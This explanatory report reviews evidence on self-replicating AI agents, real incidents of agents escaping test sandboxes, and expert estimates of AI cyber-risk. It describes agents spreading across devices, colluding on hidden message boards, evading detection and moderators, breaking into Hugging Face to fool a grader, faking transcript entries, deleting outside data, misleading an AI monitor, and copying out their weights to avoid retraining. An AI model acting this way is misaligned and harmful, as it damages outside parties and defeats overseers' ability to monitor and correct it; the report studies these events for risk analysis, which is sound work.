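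According to Barrett, the researchers networked the boxes themselves. The experiment therefore shows that cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model, but not that an agent could build such a network from hijacked boxes. Boxes in different homes would also have to exchange data over the internet, which would presumably slow the model further.

Running a model is also much easier than getting useful work out of it. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a one-billion-parameter model on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, as much as one of Anthropic's boxes had. The model was given three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

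Anthropic's set-up experiments used better models. One, with 9 billion parameters, got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware, from tiny developer boards to Mac computers. Barrett reports that in the test where copies left notes for their successors, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The models did not change, so all of the gain came from the notes.

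The experiment on spread most closely resembled a computer worm. The researchers built a sealed-off network of eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud and started an agent on one of them. The agent had to find another device, get onto it, install a model, start it and repeat the process. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials. According to Cybernews, none of the other open-weight models in the study completed the cycle. The Korea Times reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also do it. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 38% and 96%.

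Two features of the test made success much more likely. First, the researchers had left the devices without password protection, so the agent did not have to break in, and Anthropic itself calls the results an "upper bound" on real-world success. Second, GLM-5.2, which is far too big for a television box, did not have to copy itself. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile but detailed account, explains that it worked from its own server and put a much smaller model, from Meta's Llama family, on every device it reached.

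The second feature matters more for the claim that such a replicator has no central point to shut off. GLM-5.2 ran on a server, and none of the eight devices held a copy of it. The small models it installed were running, but no model of that size had completed the cycle. Switching off the server would presumably have stopped the spread at once, as police stop a botnet by seizing its control servers. The claim describes a future replicator whose small copies could do GLM-5.2's job.

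Anthropic expects that a model small enough to run on cheap devices will match GLM-5.2's replication ability by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. The forecast is therefore demanding, because a model that runs on household hardware would have to catch up with GLM-5.2 in about six months.

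Palisade's results give some support to the trend. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters never completed a copy in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Engadget that he would have expected to be really worried by about summer 2027, but that Anthropic's staff may know more than he does about what is coming.

Even if the forecast is right, it only covers passing Anthropic's test. A small model as good as GLM-5.2 could spread between devices without passwords, as GLM-5.2 did, but it would still have to find such devices on the open internet and run fast enough on them to outpace clean-up. Better hardware might help with speed, since TechRadar notes that newer security cameras and video-conferencing equipment come with chips designed to run small AI models. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue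 replicator".

### Copies, fragments and "vendor exaggeration"

Michael Bailey considers "self-replicating" something of a misnomer because each of Anthropic's boxes held only a fragment of a model. He also told Engadget that the break-in was trivial and that Anthropic had not shown "in a compelling way" that AI could do the human work of adapting malware to new devices.

Bailey is right about Anthropic's study, and the separate server in the spreading test strengthens the point. But the objection doesn't extend to replication in general. Palisade's Qwen models put complete working copies of themselves on new machines. The Toronto worm did the same wherever it found a graphics processor, and used cheaper machines to carry out instructions sent from elsewhere, much as Bailey expects a real AI botnet to do. The distinction therefore affects where a replicator can run, because full copies currently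 need expensive hardware.

Bailey adds that worms can change both their appearance and their behaviour, and that an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to do the same. This seems too strong, because the Toronto worm changed its method of attack for each machine without any retraining. Its model generated a new plan from what it observed. Retraining would matter more for a replicator that had to improve its general hacking ability over months or years.

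Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News that the study was an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". He does not consider running a small model on cheap televisions a security crisis. It is reasonable to suspect a sales motive, since Engadget notes that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public soon after the study came out.

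Groups with no AI model to sell have reported findings similar to Anthropic's. The Fudan and Toronto teams are mostly academics, and the Toronto worm did more, under harder conditions, than anything in Anthropic's study. Palisade isn't neutral because it campaigns about AI risk, but it published its counts of refusals and failures, so anyone can recalculate its headline figures. Canal's guess about Anthropic is that AI companies really are afraid of each other's recklessness.

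If anyone exaggerated, it was people at Anthropic in how they talked about the experiments. According to Freedom Bunker, Freeman wrote on social media that such replicators are coming "whatever we do". Five trials on eight unprotected devices can't support that much certainty. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver told Global News that a worm could improvise ways to hijack devices as it goes, and the trials do support that weaker concern.

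### Time, defenders and motive

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large panel of experts, concluded that AI agents could not yet operate autonomously for sustained periods. Three months later, a 27-billion-parameter model copied itself across three countries' borders without human help, and in June the Toronto worm ran unattended for a week. Autonomous operation is now feasible against poorly secured targets.

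The tests were too short to show whether agents could sustain self-replication. Palisade stopped its chain after three copies, and the Toronto runs ended after seven days, while Conficker was still on nearly a million computers after six years. No agent had to earn money, pay for a server or hold on to a machine whose owner wanted it back. Keeping access was one of the abilities that the AI Security Institute found weak in December 2025. As far as anyone has shown, the February judgement still holds for the open internet, but it can no longer rest on the idea that models are unable to find a machine, break in and start a copy.

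The absence of defenders is harder to correct for, because it is unclear how good they would be. An agent that moves a model the size of the larger Qwen has to transfer about 119 gigabytes, and the new copy keeps a graphics processor busy. Air and colleagues accept that these signs are visible but say people may miss them, because their agents used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently, and because large model files and busy processors are normal at companies that work with AI.

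They also compare the 30 to 60 minutes that a copy takes with the 10 days that companies typically need to detect an intrusion. This comparison probably makes the agents look harder to catch than they are, because ordinary intruders try to be quiet and few copy 119 gigabytes onto a machine they have just entered. A fair test would have a security team try to remove the agents and would measure how long they lasted. It would also give a first estimate of the clean-up rate, which is currently a guess in the growth models.

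The experiments also understate what agents could do in some respects. Palisade did not train any model for replication or tune its harness to a particular model, and the Toronto team limited its use of concealment. A well-funded attacker would train and tune its models and make fuller use of concealment. Easy targets raise the measured success rates and these limits lower them, so it is unknown whether the rates are higher or lower overall than they would be on the internet.

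All of the headline success rates come from agents instructed to replicate. The evidence on whether models would try it unasked is mixed. Air and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that over half of the models they tested attempted to copy themselves when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. They also cite Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who found that Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% of trials in the control condition.

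Both experiments gave the model a strong reason and an easy opportunity to copy itself. The AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests up to December 2025, even as the models' ability rose twelvefold. Air and colleagues suspect this won't last, because developers are training agents to pursue long projects, and an agent that stays running and controls more resources is more likely to finish one. Their argument is plausible, but so far it rests more on theory than on observed behaviour.

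An AI system's own motives matter more in some threat models than in others. In METR's rogue replication scenario, an agent that escapes from its developer has to want to keep running, or at least have a goal that copying itself would help it achieve. A criminal who releases a worm gives it a goal in the opening instruction, as the researchers did in these tests. The laboratory evidence is therefore much stronger for a botnet that somebody starts on purpose than for one that starts itself.

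## What autonomous agents have done outside the laboratory

The best-documented incidents on the open internet involve agents that misused or broke into systems nobody had told them to touch. Where criminals or spies deliberately used agents, most public information about each case comes from a single company.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of ready-made code for the Ruby programming language. More than 2,000 packages arrived on 11 and 12 May alone, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, and RubyGems closed new sign-ups for four days. The packages used a connected service's computers to fetch documents from British council websites. Anyone can read those documents for free, so the agents probably had research questions to answer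 and no ordinary access to the web. This fits OpenAI's statement that its agents had used the platform "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks".

That explanation leaves out the agents' attempt to steal other users' login keys through a flaw that came to light only in July. RubyGems found no sign that the attempt had succeeded, but the researchers who traced the attack could not rule it out.

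RubyGems knew in May that it was under attack, but the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety non-profit, did not publicly link the attack to OpenAI until September. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) finds it more convincing that the agents went after the same sort of files, by similar methods, as agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged. According to the researchers, OpenAI had never told RubyGems who was responsible. Willison considers this bad whether the company couldn't find the attack in its own records or found it and kept quiet.

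The acknowledged agents took over DseWiki, a nearly dormant German website for programmers that anyone can edit. According to Willison's timeline, they began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned up on 2 June. Two weeks later, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, more than one a minute, day and night. When the moderator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents noticed and made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI ended the runs, but there was a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

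Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names that the agents gave themselves. The agents shared test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that some also discussed how to avoid detection and keep their messages available after the agents stopped running.

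*OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, by Satter and Seetharaman, reports that investigators agree the agents used more than ten other sites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008 and link shorteners at two universities. The researchers who discovered the activity on DseWiki think OpenAI had told the agents to look for answers on the web without posting anything, and that quirks in old websites let them post anyway. The damage was slight. DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, and Satter and Seetharaman describe the behaviour as in some ways "closer to spam" than to hacking.

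OpenAI's most serious case began with messages of the same kind. In May, agents in training started leaving notes for each other on an internal server, although OpenAI meant most of them to work alone. On 26 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator control of that server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the server failed under the agents' traffic. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, the agents had a new message board and access to the public internet.

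Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Each agent's task was to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof, but mistakes in the test made some of these tasks impossible.

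Within hours, the agents on the board had found a way to work out the code for any task. But they assumed that a grader would read their records and reject any code they had obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, but OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

The agents were well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the rest. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contain faked entries, all of them small tests. Where the investigators could see the reasoning behind such tampering, it was about the automated grader and not about deceiving people.

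OpenAI reports that the agents went from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July, after another alarm, this time over a break-in to its own systems. Agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator access there by using material that earlier agents had left behind.

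Anthropic looked for similar cases in its own records. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September, all from hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic gives the details:

- Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with a fictional target of a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.
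- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library for the Python language. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped once it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems in January 2026, after it found no way to abort its task.

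Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and each agent worked alone. Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. It failed and used a free email service instead.

### Agents that people sent

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations at once. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said it believed this was the first documented large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention" (quoted in Schneier, *AI as Cyberattacker*).

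People chose the campaign's targets and approved the main steps, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. Outside specialists complained that the company had published none of the technical traces that other defenders would need to check its account or look for the same intruders. Critics mostly doubted how independent and effective the agents had been, not whether the campaign took place.

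An operation that the security company Symantec found in the summer of 2026 looks more like a botnet. Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy for attackers that posed as an AI service left open to the internet. An attacking agent tried to recruit it and sent the decoy its full instructions. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode'*, the agent searches for exposed AI services, steals databases and login details, and installs software that mines cryptocurrency for its operators. The instructions allow up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Because the victims pay for the computing and the AI models, each break-in can fund the next.

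This weakens Rob T. Lee's argument that a swarm's need for computing power keeps it under control. A provider can cancel a stolen key, but it can't shut down an open-weight model running on a stranger's badly secured server. Sysdig, a cloud security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly exposed servers in more than 130 countries running one popular program for such models, though many are probably too weak to run a model that can hack well.

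Sysdig has also documented what it considers the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent, which Sysdig named JadePuffer, broke into an exposed server, stole login details and destroyed data in a company's working database, according to Slashdot's *AI Agent Executes 'First' End-To-End Ransomware Attack*. The attack couldn't have earned anything, because the Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a textbook example from developer documentation, Forkast reports. Sysdig thinks the agent probably reproduced the address from its training data, though a human operator may have left it as a placeholder. METR and Rohlf both treat earning money as one of the easier steps for a criminal agent, but JadePuffer failed at it after succeeding at the break-in.

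### Which cases lasted and which did serious damage

For each case, the table shows who directed it, how many victims it had, how long it lasted, whether people could undo the harm and what it cost.

| Case | Who directed it | Victims | Duration | Reversible? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May 2026 | Nobody; OpenAI's agents misbehaved | One platform and its new users | About a week | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Four days without sign-ups |
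| German wiki and similar sites, May to July 2026 | Nobody; OpenAI's agents misbehaved | One wiki and 10 to 23 other sites | Almost six weeks | Yes, by deleting the posts | Hours of unpaid work |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nobody; OpenAI's agents misbehaved | Hugging Face and a few accounts elsewhere | Three days | Mostly, but copied data stays copied | No figure |
| Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | Nobody; Claude misbehaved | Several organisations and 15 systems | 10 to 34 hours per run | Partly; one agent deleted records | No figure |
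| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A state | About 30 targets, few break-ins | Unclear | No, for stolen secrets | No figure |
| Cryptocurrency-mining agent, 2026 | Criminals | Unknown | Apparently still active | Yes for the mining, no for stolen data | Unknown |
| JadePuffer, 2026 | Probably a criminal | One known | Unclear | No, for destroyed data | No figure |

None of these cases came near catastrophe. Even if the Hugging Face break-in cost $50 million in staff time, rebuilt systems and lost business, which is probably an overestimate, it would take twenty such incidents to reach the $1 billion threshold in California law. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from any of the cases.

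The clearest example of persistence is the German wiki, where the agents returned after one clean-up and made backups to survive the next. OpenAI had the same problem on its own systems. On 5 and 6 July it dealt with the accounts and flaws it had found, but it then launched tens of thousands of new agents, some of which rebuilt what it had removed. In terms of the growth model, OpenAI itself was supplying the inflow of new infections, which also made the problem easy to end once the company understood it. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the model most responsible.

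These agents made thousands of edits, uploads and messages but, unlike a botnet, affected very few victims. Only the cryptocurrency-mining agent seems to aim for many victims over a long period, as botnets usually do, and nobody outside the operation knows how far it has got. It is therefore the closest case to persistent high-volume harm, but also the one with the weakest evidence.

The access the agents gained is more worrying than what they did with it. RubyGems, PyPI and Hugging Face all supply software or AI models to very large numbers of other organisations, so they are the kind of provider that worries Madduluri. Fifteen systems installed Claude's malicious package, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions. The difference is partly luck, because the agents were trying to get documents, test answers and access, and damaging the suppliers' customers would not have helped.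 An agent with the same access and a destructive goal could have done far more harm, though a popular supplier would have noticed a destructive package sooner.

### Negligence or early warning

Many people attribute these incidents to carelessness. Vishal Misra blames OpenAI's training and security, and California is suing the company, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, told Satter and Seetharaman that responsibility lies with the people and organisations behind the agents.

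OpenAI's own chronology supports this view. In late May, a team at the company saw agents using a message board and getting onto the internet. Alarms followed on 27 June and 5 July, but the hacking tests resumed two days after the second alarm. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why they behaved as they did afterwards. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it saw was a simulation. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI incident with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the setting was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.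 Anthropic now regards the behaviour as misalignment, a mixture of recklessness and a habit of interpreting the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue.

The internal model stopped on its own, but it kept attacking in most of the researchers' reruns of that case, so its stopping is less reassuring than it looks.

Amodei sees the Hugging Face break-in as an early sign of catastrophe, and one of the investigators also found it alarming. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the investigator recalls assuming that press reports of agents "leaving notes" were a garbled account of something harmless, then finding several working communication systems. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, suggests that escapes may be "the new normal" and worries that agents with their own channels could more easily develop goals their developers never intended. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the reports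 on the wiki and RubyGems, had not expected such blatant misbehaviour this soon, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

Wijk and colleagues provide good evidence for part of this reading. Together, the agents reached results that they probably couldn't have reached alone. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the board during the attack joined in, and many recognised in their reasoning that it was out of scope. But those 533 were far from a random sample. Agents usually found the board because they had an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat, and most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never took part.

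The investigators couldn't examine the potential for catastrophe because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. As far as the evidence shows, the agents were trying to pass a test. None of them tried to earn money for itself or set up a copy of itself elsewhere, the steps that METR's rogue replication scenario requires after an agent escapes.

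According to OpenAI's report, the agents that built the July message board ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board existed, which fits both readings. OpenAI may have accidentally taught its model that looking for other agents helps. That would be careless, but it would also mean that a habit from training survived a change of server, rules and task. The misbehaviour also can't be blamed entirely on tests that ask for hacking, because the agents in the wiki and RubyGems cases seem to have been answering research questions. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London made this point about the wiki to Seetharaman and Satter.

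Much of the disagreement is about whether such behaviour will fade as developers work on it. Anthropic built a replica of the PyPI incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The drop counts against Amodei's assumption that the misbehaviour would stay as bad while abilities grew. But 30% is a high rate for actions of that kind, and the newer models took them only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. The test therefore doesn't show how they would behave in a real setting.

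Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything and its usual safeguards are on. That assessment seems right for single incidents, but it applies less to a developer that runs millions of agents in training with those safeguards off, as every developer of strong models now does to some extent.

### What the record leaves out

Developers find some of these incidents themselves, but their searches are imperfect. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It missed the fourth incident because staff hadn't known to include the batch of transcripts that contained it. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. But an AI model did the second stage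 of the reading, and Anthropic's tests showed that Mythos 5's insistence that it was in a simulation could persuade an AI monitor that no harm was being done.

Outside investigators depend on what the developer lets them see. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May activity and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and it could remove non-public information from the text. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that an inquiry on these terms wasn't independent, and that the investigators had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. The investigators did find that one analysis agent had played down a clearly deceptive act. They also say that OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, and that they disclosed any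 removal that was important to their conclusions.

Outsiders made the other discoveries, and their counts vary. One researcher tallied 18 further sites where OpenAI's agents had left messages, and the group that found the wiki tallied 23. Axios reports a volunteer group's count of 14, most of them a handful of posts without independent confirmation. People who count wildlife have a method for estimating a total from two incomplete counts. They multiply the two counts and divide by the number of animals on both lists. If 15 sites were on both of the longer lists, the total would be about 28, and if only six were, it would be 69. (Both overlaps are invented.)

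The method assumes that the two searches were independent, but most investigators searched for the same names and scraps of text from the German wiki. Nobody would have listed a site where the agents used different names, so even the higher figure could be too low. METR had recorded dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

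Each honeypot, or decoy system, attracts only attackers who want what it appears to offer. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, ran an ordinary decoy server for about three months and found eight possible AI agents among 8.1 million hacking attempts, or about one in a million. Symantec's decoy recorded over 127,000 requests in the summer of 2026, but the two counts can't be compared to measure growth in agent attacks. Symantec's decoy posed as an exposed AI service, and its total includes every request, most of which came from attackers scanning for targets or trying stolen keys.

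Anthropic could discover the 2025 espionage campaign because the hackers used its model on its servers. As attackers move to open-weight models, developers will see a smaller share of attacks.

These gaps make persistent harm harder to detect than catastrophe. A loss of a billion dollars would be hard to hide, even if investigators took months to work out that an AI agent had caused it. An operation that takes a little computing power from each of many badly run servers could go unnoticed for years or be mistaken for ordinary crime. The lack of any known catastrophe is therefore fairly good evidence that none has happened, but the short list of known persistent operations is poor evidence that there are few.

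## Expert estimates of probability and cost

Any comparison of the two kinds of harm depends on judgement, because there is no known AI catastrophe to count and the list of persistent operations is incomplete. The most detailed attempt is by Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, to ask security experts and skilled forecasters about AI-enabled worms that destroy data.

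### The question GovAI asked

Respondents had to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 finds that the best AI models enable 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to build an "elite exploit" in three months of full-time work. In this scenario, anyone can download the models, which have no safeguards. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. Halstead and Righetti call one elite if it needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run any program remotely, gives at least administrator-level control, and works on more than 10 million systems.

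Halstead and Righetti chose the ability to develop exploits like EternalBlue because they think its rarity explains why worms like WannaCry and NotPetya are so uncommon. Both worms used EternalBlue, a leaked National Security Agency tool that reportedly took the agency nearly a year to develop. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an exploit of this kind. Halstead and Righetti argue that if the world's 10,000 to 100,000 lone professional hackers could make such exploits, the supply would be so large that prices would collapse.

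The survey was a small pilot. Of 33 people invited, 21 answered in July and August 2025, and 17 in December 2025 and January 2026. Thirteen in each wave were superforecasters, people with high scores in earlier forecasting tournaments. The other eight in the first wave and four in the second were security experts. With four answers, the median is halfway between the middle two, so one changed answer can move it a long way.

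### From attackers to expected damage

Halstead and Righetti's risk model sorts attackers into five classes. Capability is the chance that an attacker in a class could build a data-destroying worm within a year, which takes both an elite exploit and the skill to turn it into a worm. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would release such a worm if able to. Capability multiplied by willingness gives *p*, the yearly chance of an attack from that class. The chance of an attack from any of the five is

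*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

and the expected damage is *P* multiplied by the cost of an attack. The table gives the median estimates for a world without further AI progress. Each cell lists Halstead and Righetti's own figure, then the experts', then the superforecasters'.

| Attackers | Estimated number | At least one willing | Can build an elite exploit | Can do the rest |
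|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | About 1 million | 99 / 90 / 99% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 1% |
| Lone professionals | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85 / 85 / 99% | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5% | 8 / 0 / 7% |
| Skilled teams, such as criminal gangs | 100 to 1,000 | 4 / 60 / 90% | 6 / 1 / 25% | 33 / 5 / 50% |
| Second-tier states, such as North Korea | 10 to 50 | 4 / 57 / 18% | 33 / 27 / 70% | 100 / 55 / 95% |
| Top-tier states | About 5 | 3 / 35 / 5% | 95 / 94 / 95% | 100 / 98 / 99% |

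On Halstead and Righetti's own figures, the top-tier states contribute about 2.9% a year (95% × 100% × 3%) and the second-tier states about 1.3%. The other classes add almost nothing, so the total is about 4% a year. The superforecasters' medians give about 26% and the experts' about 38%. Multiplying medians is a shortcut, as the model itself runs simulations over ranges of values. At 38% a year, the 16 years to 2025 would have produced about six such worms. Only two major ones appeared, so the experts' figures look too high.

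The number of attackers has no separate term and enters only through willingness, which is higher for a large class because somebody in it will probably want to cause chaos. In hindsight, Halstead and Righetti think a separate term might have been better. It would matter most in the scenario they care about, because a willingness of 99% is consistent with either five willing professionals or five hundred. Suppose AI gave a quarter of professionals an elite exploit and 8% of those could do the rest, so that 2% could build the whole worm. The chance that at least one willing professional could build it would be about 10% with five of them and nearly 100% with five hundred.

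Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage figures themselves, reasoning that these depend more on economics than on security expertise. The model uses a range of $1 billion to $150 billion per attack, with the upper figure taken from Lloyd's insurance scenarios.

### What the survey found

In the scenario where AI spreads elite exploits, the model's expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The 90% ranges around the estimates span a factor of ten to a hundred.

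Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents directly for the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. In the AI scenario, the median expert's estimate rose 3.5-fold, from about 12% to 41%, and the median superforecaster's tripled, from about 5% to 15%.

Experts and superforecasters also estimated the total damage from all such worms in the year. The median expert estimate rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster estimate from $10 billion to $33 billion. The initial estimates are more than ten times the average yearly damage since 2009, and Halstead and Righetti find them implausible.

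The model leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. Halstead and Righetti expect a release of more capable models to raise the risk for two weeks to three months, while users are still installing fixes, and are unsure what happens after that. The extra $1 billion to $10 billion a year may therefore apply to the few months after each release, whereas fraud losses have no comparable end date.

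Respondents largely agreed that lone hackers can't yet build elite exploits and that top-tier states can. They disagreed much more about motives. For skilled teams, Halstead and Righetti put willingness at 4%, the experts at 60% and the superforecasters at 90%. The case for a low figure is that worms attract too much attention. Russia rarely prosecutes hackers, but it arrested members of the DarkSide gang after their attack on the US company Colonial Pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. Worms also make little money. WannaCry earned North Korea about $250,000, while the country's hackers later took up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange.

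This argument works well for criminal gangs and less well for terrorist groups, which are in the same class and may not care about arrest. But the 90% figure is hard to reconcile with the past, because some gangs were able to build worms between 1998 and 2008, yet none released one that it expected to cause national-scale damage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) suggests that discussion alone won't settle such differences. Nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Their estimates varied most for quantities such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage done. GovAI's risk model would leave out much of this disagreement, because Halstead and Righetti set the damage per attack themselves and did not include a separate term for the number of attackers.

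The timing forecast has held up worst. In their summary, Halstead and Righetti write that the median expert expected the imagined test result in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but the body of their report gives 2032 and 2030. They now call these forecasts conservative, because AI models improved sharply just after the survey closed. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, released within months, did so 181 times.

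Halstead and Righetti still thought in 2026 that nobody had met their bar. None of the exploits Anthropic described had all four elite features, and the company had offered Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations. But Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet the bar.

The Forecasting Research Institute checked forecasts from an earlier tournament against 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts had done equally well overall, and both groups had underestimated the pace of AI progress.

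### How likely experts think an AI catastrophe is

Two larger surveys covered AI risks in general. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the answers that 272 experts gave in late 2025 in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds. According to MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, the experts divided 100 points for each of 24 risks among five levels of harm that might occur between 2025 and 2030. The top level, catastrophe, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of something like democratic norms.

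The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments carry on as they are. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, they put the chance at 21.5% (Axios, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, 2026), or about 12% with affordable precautions (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

There are good reasons not to take these percentages literally. A respondent with no opinion who spread the points evenly would put 20 on catastrophe, close to the highest average in the study. The percentages also don't combine sensibly, since if 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the experts were presumably counting some of the same disasters several times. The ranking of the risks is probably more informative than the percentages.

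The definition of catastrophe also mixes the two threat models, because losses of $100 billion over five years need not come from one event. The FBI's total for reported internet crime in 2025, about $21 billion, would pass that threshold in five years without growing. One panellist quoted by PPC Land objected that losses already cross some of the study's lower thresholds if people count every designer who loses a year's work to AI. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that the experts thought fraud and scams could reshape business and society even without a catastrophe.

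*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey from May and June 2026, separates the two better. It reports the views of the institute's regular panel on a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters. The table shows the median expert's estimates. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

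| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The estimates for 2030 are far below MIT's 21.5%, but this may not reflect much disagreement, because the thresholds differ. These estimates used a threshold of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, while MIT's was one million deaths or a large financial loss. For a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

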